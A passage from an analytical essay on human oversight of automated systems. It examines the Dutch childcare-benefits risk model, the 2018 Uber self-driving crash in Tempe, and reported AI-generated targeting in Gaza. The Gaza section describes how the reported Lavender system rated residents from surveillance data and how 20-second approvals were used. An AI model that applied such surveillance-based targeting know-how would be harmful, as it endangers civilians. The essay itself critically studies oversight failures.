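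The parliamentary committee that investigated the affair in 2020 similarly found in its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), that the administrative courts had for years helped sustain an extremely harsh practice that the law did not require. It also criticised parliament for passing legislation that took too little account of individual circumstances.

In 2024, after 40 public hearings under oath, a House of Representatives committee of inquiry concluded that all three branches of government had failed. Parliament had passed poor laws and not fixed them, agencies had acted unlawfully, and the courts had known about the policy's devastating results and ignored them. The committee recommended moving the Administrative Jurisdiction Division from the Council of State, which also advises the government on new laws, to the ordinary judiciary.

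These answers are compatible, even though a law that allowed a milder approach was arguably not the problem, because some people were better placed than others to use the discretion. Toeslagen's leadership could have adopted a proportional policy and defended it in court. Ministers could have proposed an amendment, and parliament did add a hardship clause in 2020. A caseworker handling the mother's file was in a much weaker position, because reducing the benefit by €96 before October 2019 would have gone against her employer's policy and the highest court's reading of the law.

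The caseworker had real authority, but she could only release the full benefit if she found no fault or take it all away if she found one. She could not choose a response proportionate to a €100 mistake. As a result, a caseworker who noticed the shortfall did more damage than one who missed it.

### The Palmen memo

Like the caseworkers, Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at Toeslagen, had limited influence. In March 2017, after the Council of State had ruled in favour of one of the parents, she wrote a memo about CAF 11. She concluded that Toeslagen had acted reprehensibly and advised it to compensate the families.

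Her managers did not follow the advice. The Ombudsman published his critical report that August without having seen the memo, and most of the parents waited years longer for compensation. The memo did not become public until the parliamentary investigation in 2020.

Palmen's memo was about the CAF 11 group investigation, not the risk classification model, so it does not show that Toeslagen knew the model was discriminatory. It does weaken the defence that officials were simply applying a harsh law, because Palmen, the tax authority's own lawyer, told the authority in writing that she thought it had gone beyond the law in CAF 11.

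Colleen Taylor, the Australian compliance officer who objected to Robodebt, worked on individual files and had no say over policy. Palmen had legal expertise, access to senior managers and a recent court ruling that supported her. Her advice still did not change the treatment of about 300 families, so a caseworker who doubted the treatment of one family had little reason to expect a better response.

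### The claim that a person took each decision

The Dutch state has never denied that the model selected claims. It argues that selecting a claim is different from deciding it, and that an official made the decision after looking at the file. Toeslagen's director told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that the caseworker judged whether a parent was entitled to the benefit. The regulator accepted the legal part of this argument, concluding that the model did not make "solely automated" decisions, which European privacy law restricts, because high-risk claims went to a member of staff.

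The government made a related argument against Amnesty, pointing out that the regulator had not found officials ending benefits because of a parent's nationality after the model selected that parent. Amnesty replied that it had never accused individual officials of this. Non-Dutch parents were more likely to be checked, which Amnesty considered discrimination regardless of what the official did next.

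Suppose two mothers have each paid €100 too little. The model flags the first, perhaps partly because she is not Dutch, but not the second. A caseworker reads the first mother's file carefully, finds the shortfall and ends her benefit. The second mother's payment goes out automatically, though Toeslagen might still discover her mistake when it settles her benefit for the year. The caseworker would have ended the second mother's benefit too if the model had flagged her, so the difference in their treatment comes from the model.

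The state's argument has some force. The model suggested no amount and no verdict, so Dutch caseworkers were not copying a result from a computer, unlike the officers who averaged incomes by hand in the early months of Robodebt. A caseworker could clear a claim without overriding anything. If caseworkers cleared most flagged claims, their review gave parents real protection against the model's false alarms. The best evidence would be the share of flagged claims they approved unchanged, compared with the share for claims selected at random.

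Even if a caseworker cleared most of the flagged claims, she could not undo the weeks or months for which Toeslagen had already withheld the payment. She also could not object that the model had selected a claim for a bad reason, because she did not know the reason. If she had seen 8 points for nationality on file after file, she might have raised the alarm years before the regulator did. Dutch guidance now asks for "meaningful" human intervention after an automated selection, and whether intervention is meaningful depends on what the reviewer can see and do.

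The cabinet did not rely on the caseworkers' role when it apologised. In the DG Toeslagen's formal reply to Amnesty, *Reactie op uw rapport* (2021), the cabinet accepted that Toeslagen's approach to fraud had been unfair and biased, and that parents without Dutch nationality had been more likely to be checked for that reason alone.

The caseworker's involvement also limited parents' legal rights. As Amnesty International explains, European privacy law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision only if the decision is fully automated. This right therefore covered parents with low scores, whose claims the computer approved by itself, but not parents with high scores, whose claims were reviewed by a caseworker who could not have told them how the model worked.

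## The Tempe crash: a test operator relied on for emergency braking

In Tempe, Arizona, Uber was testing a self-driving car with an operator in the driver's seat. The car did not wait for her to approve its movements, whereas a flagged Dutch childcare claim waited, sometimes for weeks, until a caseworker opened the file. Her job was to watch and interrupt, and the car kept going if she did nothing. Baum and Laux call a person in this role a "switch".

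At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018 the car, a modified Volvo XC90, struck Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue. She died at the scene. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down. She turned the wheel a fiftieth of a second before the impact. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), Herzberg was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car.

Vasquez could take control of the car at once, without anyone's permission, by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob. Under Uber's procedures, operators had to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake. They also had to note unusual events on a tablet mounted on the dashboard.

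Her information was more limited. She could see the road, but while the car was moving the tablet showed only the route and the car's progress along it. It did not show how the software had classified the objects ahead, so an operator could not tell when its classifications were unreliable.

Uber supplied most of the driving data for the investigation. The NTSB compared it with recordings from Volvo's control modules and found that the two matched on the car's movements, which makes the timeline more reliable.

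### From detection to impact

The driving system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted its path from how objects of that class usually move and where the object had been so far.

This method failed for Herzberg because of how Uber designed the software. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. It treated objects in the "other" class as stationary. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

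| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | What the system predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | First detection, by radar; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
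| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Vasquez turns the wheel |

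The system therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each standing still or moving along the neighbouring lane. The car slowed by a few miles per hour in the last seconds, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required very abrupt braking or braking harder than 0.71 g (71 percent of the acceleration due to gravity). When the software detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, a feature Uber called "action suppression", because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no sound or light alerted the operator when it began.

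If the hazard remained after one second, the software braked hard only when braking within its limits could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe.

Based on its recorded speeds, the car was roughly 73 feet from the point of impact when the suppression began. Stopping in that distance would have required braking at about 0.85 g, which was more than Uber allowed its software to use but less than the 0.92 g that Tempe police measured for the car on that road. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so even an immediate command might not have stopped the car in time. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car would have reached Herzberg's position at about 19 mph instead of 39, with about a quarter of the kinetic energy.

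### Volvo's emergency braking

The Volvo had a factory-installed system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver and brake automatically. Uber's engineers, with Volvo's help, had set it to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. According to both companies, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

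Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the 20 variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk out of its path, without any help from the driver. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

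These results favour Volvo somewhat, because the company ran the simulation itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system's stated limit for avoiding or softening collisions with pedestrians was also 43 mph, slightly below the speed of the test car. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got broadly similar results on a closed track using a standard Volvo and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

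The technical conflict was also solvable. Before Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command took priority. The NTSB objected that Uber had removed a layer of protection against the developmental system's faults without fully replacing it, which made safety depend more on the operator. It did not object to the system having faults, since the purpose of testing is to find them.

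### How long an attentive operator had

Whether Vasquez could have prevented the crash depends on how far away she could have seen Herzberg and how much road the car needed to stop. At 44 mph the car covered about 64.5 feet per second. Braking at 0.92 g takes off about 29.6 feet per second of speed each second. The stopping time and distance are therefore

*t* = *v* / *a* = 64.5 / 29.6 ≈ 2.2 seconds

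*d* = *v*² / (2*a*) = 64.5² / 59.2 ≈ 70 feet

The NTSB gives the stopping time as 2.1 seconds. It measured the time available to the operator from two starting points. The first was 5.6 seconds before impact, when the system detected Herzberg and a person in the driver's seat already had a clear line of sight to her. But the car was still in a curve, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane. The second was 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car came out of the curve and Herzberg was entering the lane next to the car's.

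The investigators subtracted the car's stopping time from each of these times. This left 3.5 seconds from the first detection and about 1.9 seconds from the end of the curve, which they summarised as 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking.

The method is cautious because a braking car covers less ground than one travelling at a constant speed, and the 3.9 seconds are for a car that hardly slowed down. A car that brakes steadily to a halt averages half its starting speed, so in its last 2.2 seconds it travels only as far as it would have gone in 1.1 seconds without braking. Subtracting the stopping distance from the available distance therefore gives a longer window.

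| Starting point | Distance to impact | Time to impact | Window after subtracting stopping time | Window after subtracting stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System first detects Herzberg | 350 feet | 5.6 s | 3.5 s | 4.3 s |
| Car leaves the curve | 243 feet | 3.9 s | 1.9 s | 2.7 s |

An operator who braked fully 1.5 seconds after leaving the curve would have stopped about 75 feet short of Herzberg. One who took 3 seconds to brake would have reached the point of impact at about 24 mph, perhaps after Herzberg had walked clear of it.

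Even the longer window assumes that an operator could see Herzberg in the dark. The road was brighter than it looks in the footage from the car's cameras, in which Herzberg, wearing a dark coat, becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Four nights after the crash, a police officer in similar clothes stood near the spot with a bicycle while a colleague drove the same car towards her and reported seeing her from 637 feet away. The colleague was driving at 5 mph and knew that somebody would be there, so the test shows that Herzberg was visible in time, but not how soon an unsuspecting driver would have noticed her.

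The human-factors consultant Marc Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that some normal, attentive drivers would also have hit Herzberg, because she appeared far from a junction and walked into the car's path. He also cites research in which people who had been monitoring an automated car, even briefly, reacted more slowly than people who were driving. His point about her location is weaker, because Uber had trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, and Vasquez and her colleagues said they routinely met such pedestrians.

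The difference between driving and monitoring is more important. A driver who sees a person in the road brakes, but an operator first has to judge whether the car is about to brake by itself. Uber expected its operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, so waiting a second to see what the car would do was reasonable, and it would have used up much of the 2.7 seconds. The NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would "likely" have avoided the crash or reduced its force still seems right, but the operator had a smaller margin than a driver would have had.

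The system's warnings could not have helped the operator prevent the crash, so Uber's arrangement could have prevented it only if she had noticed the danger herself. At a steady 44 mph, the last moment at which full braking could stop the car was about 1.1 seconds before impact. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so even an immediate alert would have left her a tenth of a second to respond. The actual alert came a second later, when the car was about 12 feet away.

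By the same calculation, Volvo's warning at 2.5 seconds would have left Vasquez about 1.4 seconds to look up and brake. She would have had a real chance of doing so, although that is a short time for a distracted person.

### Where Vasquez was looking

A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez's face throughout the trip. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash, and she spent 34 percent of that time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, in which a car at the speed limit covers a third of a mile. It happened on the same stretch of Mill Avenue during the previous loop.

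In roughly the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The last glance began about six seconds before impact, just before the system first detected Herzberg, and ended about one second before impact, when the car was already too close to stop.

Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. But the camera had filmed her placing a phone at the bottom of the console about 15 minutes before the drive began, and the tablet registered no touches in the 19 minutes before the crash. A video-streaming company's records showed that her account had played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip.

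The camera could not see the phone's screen. The streaming records prove that the show was playing, but not what Vasquez was looking at during each glance. According to Green, she said that she had been using Slack, a messaging app, to communicate with Uber's base as part of her job. A work message would have taken her eyes off the road just as a television show would, so what she was looking at makes no difference to whether she could have stopped the car, though it matters more for how much blame she deserves.

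About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the operator that it was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. It was the only such warning during the trip. The situation was not an emergency, so the three seconds do not measure how fast she could have reacted to a pedestrian. But her response suggests that she had come to rely on the car to alert her when she had to take over. On Mill Avenue, the alert came far too late.

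### One operator and few checks

When Vasquez joined Uber in June 2017, two people rode in each test car. According to Wired, the person in the driver's seat would ideally call out what was ahead, such as a cyclist or a stop sign, while the person in the passenger seat checked on a laptop whether the system had detected it. This gave the driver a reason to keep watching the road and a colleague who would notice if she stopped.

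In September and October 2017 Uber gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that the new tablet had made recording events simple enough for one operator, and that the change allowed it to run more cars. Some employees heard that the purpose was to spread labour costs over more miles, but Uber told Wired that cost was not a factor. The remaining operator now had more to do, including a screen task that required looking away from the road. Vasquez began training to work alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

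Other operators also used their phones on duty. Adam Caplinger, who worked for Uber in Pittsburgh, took a photograph at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. When managers showed him the footage, he saw that he had kept typing after the car started moving, which he did not remember. Flavio Beltran, who had designed a poster reminding colleagues to leave their phones alone, photographed a plane's trail. Uber fired both men. Both told Wired that they would not have taken the pictures with a second person in the car. They had an interest in saying so, but the NTSB also considered the second operator a reminder to the first of her responsibilities.

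Every test car had an inward-facing camera, so Uber could have checked what its operators were doing. But supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a colleague. One supervisor told Wired that managers did not want operators to think "we were just spying on them". Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. It employed 254 operators in Tempe alone. Because Uber checked so rarely, the 18 cases are weak evidence of how often operators broke the rule, just as a low override rate is weak evidence of how carefully caseworkers read their files.

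The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had looked at footage of Vasquez before the crash. Her colleagues had never reported her, and she received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. If her earlier trips resembled the final one, a few minutes of video would have shown the problem.

The car was harder to monitor because it was reliable. Vasquez had completed the same 11.2-mile loop 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Operators told Wired that it had been easier to concentrate in the early days, when the cars made frequent and dramatic mistakes. Uber removed the second operator while improvements in the software were making operators less dependable.

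Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers about the car division. He complained that some of its operators seemed poorly trained and that its cars had been damaged nearly every other day in February. He asked the company to put a second person back in each car and suggested that a much smaller fleet would make an accident less likely. Uber had no safety department to take up his complaints. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager.

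After the crash, Uber created a safety department and restored the second operator. It installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat has looked away for several seconds. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and test speed to 25 mph. At that speed the same car needs about 23 feet to stop, a third of what it needed on Mill Avenue. Each measure would have given Vasquez more help staying attentive or more time to recover from a lapse.

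### Probable cause and contributing causes

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three failings by Uber as contributing causes: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a reliable system less closely. It also listed as contributing causes Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

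This ranking fits poorly with the investigators' own analysis. They wrote that "humans are very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and they called Vasquez's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. In a separate statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable". He saw the same complacency in Uber's management, which removed the observer because the tests were going well. If the company could have predicted that operators would stop watching, its decision to depend on one operator seems at least as important as her failure to watch.

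Green calls the NTSB's conclusion astonishing for this reason. He suggests that transportation agencies use "probable cause" as a technical term for the last event that could have changed the outcome, and "contributing factor" for earlier ones. If so, the labels depend on when something happened and indicate little about its importance. He would rather ask who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the death. By that standard, Uber, which had months to design its tests, had a far better opportunity than Vasquez, and so did Herzberg, who could have waited for the car to pass.

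Green is persuasive about the terminology, and the NTSB does say that it assigns no fault or blame. But he also argues that Vasquez's behaviour was the inevitable result of her circumstances, which the evidence does not establish. Research on complacency shows that attention declines on average, not that every operator would spend a third of a drive looking down.

The word "contributing" can also understate Uber's part in the crash. An attentive operator would probably have prevented it, and the simulations indicated that Volvo's braking system would probably have done so too. In Uber's simulation, the September 2018 version of its software identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The operator was the last of several safeguards, and Uber had removed or weakened the others.

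Arizona had not required Uber to explain any of this before testing. A company with an operator in the car did not have to apply or meet any conditions beyond those for ordinary traffic. Arizona still allowed developers to test cars exactly as Uber had when the NTSB finished its report in November 2019.

### The criminal cases

The decision about Uber came first. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with the company, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote back that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her letter, Polk (2019), came eight months before the NTSB's final report and does not explain how her office reached that conclusion.

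Polk sent the decision on whether to charge Vasquez back to Maricopa County. She advised the police to get an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, and when. In effect, she was asking whether the operator could have intervened. Her office thought the video of the collision probably did not show the events accurately.

In September 2020 prosecutors announced that they had charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded not guilty, DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported. Street-safety advocates objected that the case left out her employer, the vehicle's manufacturer and the road's designers, according to Streetsblog's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020). The criticism of the road was fair, because the median where Herzberg may have started crossing had a brick pattern that looked like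 a footpath, alongside signs that told pedestrians not to cross. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after her death.

The case ended on 28 July 2023, when Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). A conviction for negligent homicide would have carried at least a year in prison. The plea agreement allowed the court to reclassify her offence as a misdemeanour if she completed probation, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*.

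| | Uber | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB (2019) | Contributing causes | Probable cause |
| Prosecutors | No basis for criminal liability (2019) | Charged with negligent homicide (2020) |
| Outcome | No charge | Guilty plea to endangerment, three years' probation (2023) |

Because of the plea, no jury heard the competing evidence about what an attentive operator could have seen and done.

### The moral crumple zone

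The front of a car crumples in a crash so that the people inside absorb less of the force. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can protect the system in a similar way. When the system fails, the operator bears the moral and legal responsibility despite having had limited control over what happened, and the technology keeps its reputation.

Elish develops the idea from earlier accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators relied on misleading readings. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, and they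 failed to recover from a stall that pilots learn to correct.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had traced the fault before the accidents became widely known. She therefore expects operators to be blamed mainly when an accident is public from the start and they seem to have had a chance to prevent it.

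The Tempe crash met both conditions. Within days, news sites were looping footage of Vasquez glancing down before the impact, and the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault. Elish, writing before the NTSB's final report and before the charges, questioned whether a company should give anyone the job of taking over from a car at the last moment, when decades of research show that people do it badly. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez and not Uber, which is close to what one would expect from her argument.

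"Limited control" describes Vasquez's position less well than that of the Three Mile Island operators or the Air France pilots, who were trying to do their jobs with bad information. Vasquez chose to stream a television show. She had a clear view of the road and full control of the car, and she knew she was not allowed to use her phone. She took it out before the drive started, so boredom on that trip cannot explain why it was there. An operator watching the road could probably have prevented the crash.

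Vasquez's choice may itself have been a product of the job. A person who has watched a car drive the same loop more than seventy times may reasonably come to believe that nothing will happen, and may plan to do something else during the shift. Similarly, in 2013 Google let employees commute in self-driving cars and told them to watch the road. According to Wired, they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept, and Google ended the experiment within weeks. They worked for the company that had built the cars and had every reason to know the risks. Their behaviour makes it hard to treat Vasquez as an unusual case, though it does not make what she did safe or permitted.

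Sterz and colleagues' requirement of self-control helps to separate Vasquez's responsibility from Uber's. Vasquez could have put the phone away, so she bears some responsibility. Uber decided how hard it would be for her and every other operator to keep watching for a whole shift, and how much would depend on their attention. Her use of the phone weakens Elish's argument as a defence of Vasquez, but it does not explain why Uber's choices had no criminal consequence.

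The NTSB's investigation fits the idea of a moral crumple zone less closely than the prosecutions do. The investigators documented the misclassifications, the suppressed braking and the unwatched cameras in detail, and most of their findings about the crash concern Uber. Their statement of probable cause, however, focuses on the operator looking at her phone.

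## Gaza: reported approval of AI-generated targets in seconds

The main evidence about how Israeli officers approved AI-generated targets in Gaza is the testimony of six unnamed intelligence officers. All six served in the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel of 7 October 2023 and had themselves used AI to generate targets for assassination. Abraham (2024) reported their accounts in *Lavender*, published by +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call.

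Abraham's evidence was the officers' recollections, footage of a lecture by one Israeli commander and a book by another, whereas investigators of the Tempe crash could time the operator's glances from video. The Israeli military denies the central claims. The Guardian also covered the story, but +972 had shared the officers' accounts with it (Fortune, 2024), so its coverage is not separate confirmation.

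Some of the claims come from several officers, but the best-known one comes from a single officer.

| Reported claim | Officers who made it |
|---|---|
| Lavender, an AI system, marked about 37,000 people | Four |
| Checking a target took 20 seconds | One, whom Abraham calls B. |
| The military used only unguided bombs on junior targets | Three |
| The military accepted a fixed number of civilian deaths for each junior target | Two, who gave different numbers |
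| A strike hit a family home while the target was elsewhere | Three |

On this account, an officer had to approve a person as a target before the air force could bomb him, whereas the Tempe operator could only interrupt a car that was already driving itself. How much this approval protected people depended on what the officers had to check, even though mandatory approval sounds like a stronger safeguard than the ability to interrupt.

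### How Lavender turned surveillance data into a list

According to the officers, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The system had learned the characteristics of known members from training data and gave a high rating to people who shared several of those characteristics.

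Two Israeli commanders had described a similar system before the war. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, listed factors that could raise a person's rating, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often. In a 2023 lecture, the head of the unit's AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes this tool was either Lavender or another system built on the same technology.

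The technique is called positive unlabelled learning. An ordinary classifier learns from confirmed examples of both groups it must tell apart. Here the military labels the people it already suspects of belonging to an armed group and leaves everyone else unlabelled, both civilians and any militants it has not yet found. A high rating therefore means a person resembles the existing suspects, and the resemblance can have innocent causes. Displaced people often change phones and addresses, so two of the book's examples would fit many civilians in Gaza once the war had begun.

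The ratings became a list of targets only when someone chose a threshold. B., a senior officer, said that Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak and that the number changed constantly, depending on how broadly the military defined a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the system also marked police officers and civil defence workers. When officers ran out of targets, they attacked people with lower ratings. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, objected that the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

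B. said that his superiors shouted at officers to bring more targets. The demand reached the top of the government, according to a report in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth that Ben Daniel (2026) retells in an opinion essay, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff reportedly told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets.

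### The check that took 20 seconds

In Israel's earlier wars, the officers said, senior commanders were the only people the military bombed in their homes. An intelligence officer had to cross-check the evidence that a target was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, and find out where he lived and when he was home. After 7 October, the military made every member of the military wing a target, whatever his rank. The list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands.

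About two weeks into the war, the military allowed officers to adopt Lavender's list automatically. They no longer had to find out why the system had marked someone or look at the intelligence behind the rating. For junior targets, the only remaining identity check was to make sure the person was male. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake.

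B. said of this check that he would "invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage". He did dozens of these checks a day, and said it does not take long to recognise a male voice. If the target was a man, B. had permission to bomb him, "subject to an examination of collateral damage".

The 20 seconds therefore cover one step in a longer process. Retellings tend to obscure this. Abraham's own introduction describes them as the time an officer gave each target before authorising a bombing. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* says several officers reported spending that long signing off on strikes. B. was not entirely consistent either, because he also said of the bombed houses that officers "didn't go through them one by one". He may have meant that nobody weighed the evidence against each man, which would fit the rest of his account.

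The later steps could stop a strike, but they did not return to the question of whether the man was a militant.

| Step | What software did | What people did | Did it test whether the target was a militant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Rated residents and marked those above the threshold | Checked that the target was male | Only by removing women |
| Location | Sent an alert when the target seemed to be at home | Marked the house for bombing | No |
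| Weapon | – | Chose a bomb, usually unguided for junior targets | No |
| Civilian harm | Estimated how many people were in the house | Compared the estimate with a limit | No |

A lack of time does not fully explain why the identity check was so short. If "dozens" means 60 targets a day, B. spent 20 minutes a day on the checks. Five minutes per target would have taken five hours, a heavy load that might still fit into a wartime shift. But B., who said he had "zero added value as a human", would have gained little from the extra minutes because his instructions only required him to establish that the target was a man.

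B. also said officers checked targets more thoroughly at first, but stopped once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time. Uber similarly removed the second operator from its test cars as the software improved. Automation complacency usually refers to an individual's fading attention, which researchers have also looked for in military decision-makers. But B. was describing a protocol, so even an officer who remained suspicious had no instruction to investigate further.

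### Where the 10 percent error rate comes from

Before the military approved the automatic use of Lavender's list, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected. They found that it had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases, which is the source of the widely quoted 10 percent error rate.

Checking a random sample by hand is a sensible way to test such a system, and more than the Australian government did for Robodebt, where officials never modelled how many debts were too high. But the result from the sample supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to.

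If the sample contained 300 people, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 6.6 and 13.4 percent because of sampling error alone. On a list of 37,000 people, that is between about 2,400 and 5,000 people wrongly listed.

The threshold also moved, and an error rate measured at one threshold does not apply at a lower one. Small changes matter because Lavender rated so many people. If 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong, the system had wrongly marked only about 0.16 percent of Gaza's other residents. A lower threshold that wrongly marked 0.5 percent of them would produce more than 11,000 wrong names.

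The most serious problem is that it is unclear whom the staff counted as correctly identified. Abraham first says they checked whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, but he later describes the wrong 10 percent as people outside its military wing. Hamas also ran a government, with ministries and a police force, and a ministry clerk is affiliated with Hamas but is normally a civilian under the laws of war. If the staff counted such people as correct, fewer than 90 percent of the names were lawful targets.

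### How many mistakes a check of sex could catch

Under the reported process, checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would take 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours. Ten officers working eight hours a day could finish in less than three days. At an error rate of 10 percent, 3,700 of the names would be wrong.

This is only an illustration, because the 37,000 people were marked but not necessarily attacked. The officers did not say how many names went through the check or how many of those people the air force bombed.

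The check can remove a wrong name only if the name belongs to a woman, so its value depends on how many of the 3,700 wrong names belonged to women. The table is based on the assumptions that officers recognised every woman and that all the correct names belonged to men.

| Women among the 3,700 wrong names | Wrong names removed | Wrong names approved | Error rate after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
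| 10% | 370 | 3,330 | 9.1% |
| 25% | 925 | 2,775 | 7.7% |
| 50% | 1,850 | 1,850 | 5.3% |

Even if half of the wrong names had belonged to women, 1,850 men would still have passed the check. The real share of women was probably much lower, because Lavender looked for people who resembled known militants, all of whom were men. B. said most of its mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a male relative, such as a son or brother, or to a stranger. An officer listening for a male voice would notice if the target's wife now had the phone, but not if his brother did. Nobody was assigned to find these mistakes, which, according to other officers, also involved militants' relatives and men who shared a militant's name and nickname.

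A fuller investigation would have been slow but possible. At an hour per name, 100 analysts working ten hours a day could have checked 37,000 names in 37 days. One of Abraham's sources defended the decision not to do this, arguing that a junior militant did not justify the manpower and that in war one has to accept the machine's margin of error and the risk of attacking the wrong person. He at least treated the short check as a choice about priorities, made by people who knew it would let mistakes through.

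B. gave a different reason for relying on the machine. He trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October. Grief and anger can distort an officer's judgement, but the military could have required both a high rating from Lavender and an analyst's review of the evidence, rather than relying on either alone. Its published rules require something close to that.

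### Location, weapon and expected civilian deaths

Approved names went into tracking software, including a system called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted an officer when a target seemed to have entered his family home. Fairly junior officers could decide whom to track. One said he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought someone more senior should have made such a serious decision.

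Three officers said the military used only unguided bombs against junior targets, to save its expensive precision bombs. An unguided bomb usually destroyed the whole house. The military therefore avoided striking junior targets in high-rise buildings, where it would have needed a more precise weapon to hit a single floor.

The next decision was how many civilians the strike could kill. One officer said the limit for a junior target was 20 in the first weeks, and another said 15. B. said that in the first week officers hardly considered civilian deaths. The limit then dropped to five, which made it "really difficult for us to attack", because they could not bomb a house when the whole family was at home. The limit later rose again.

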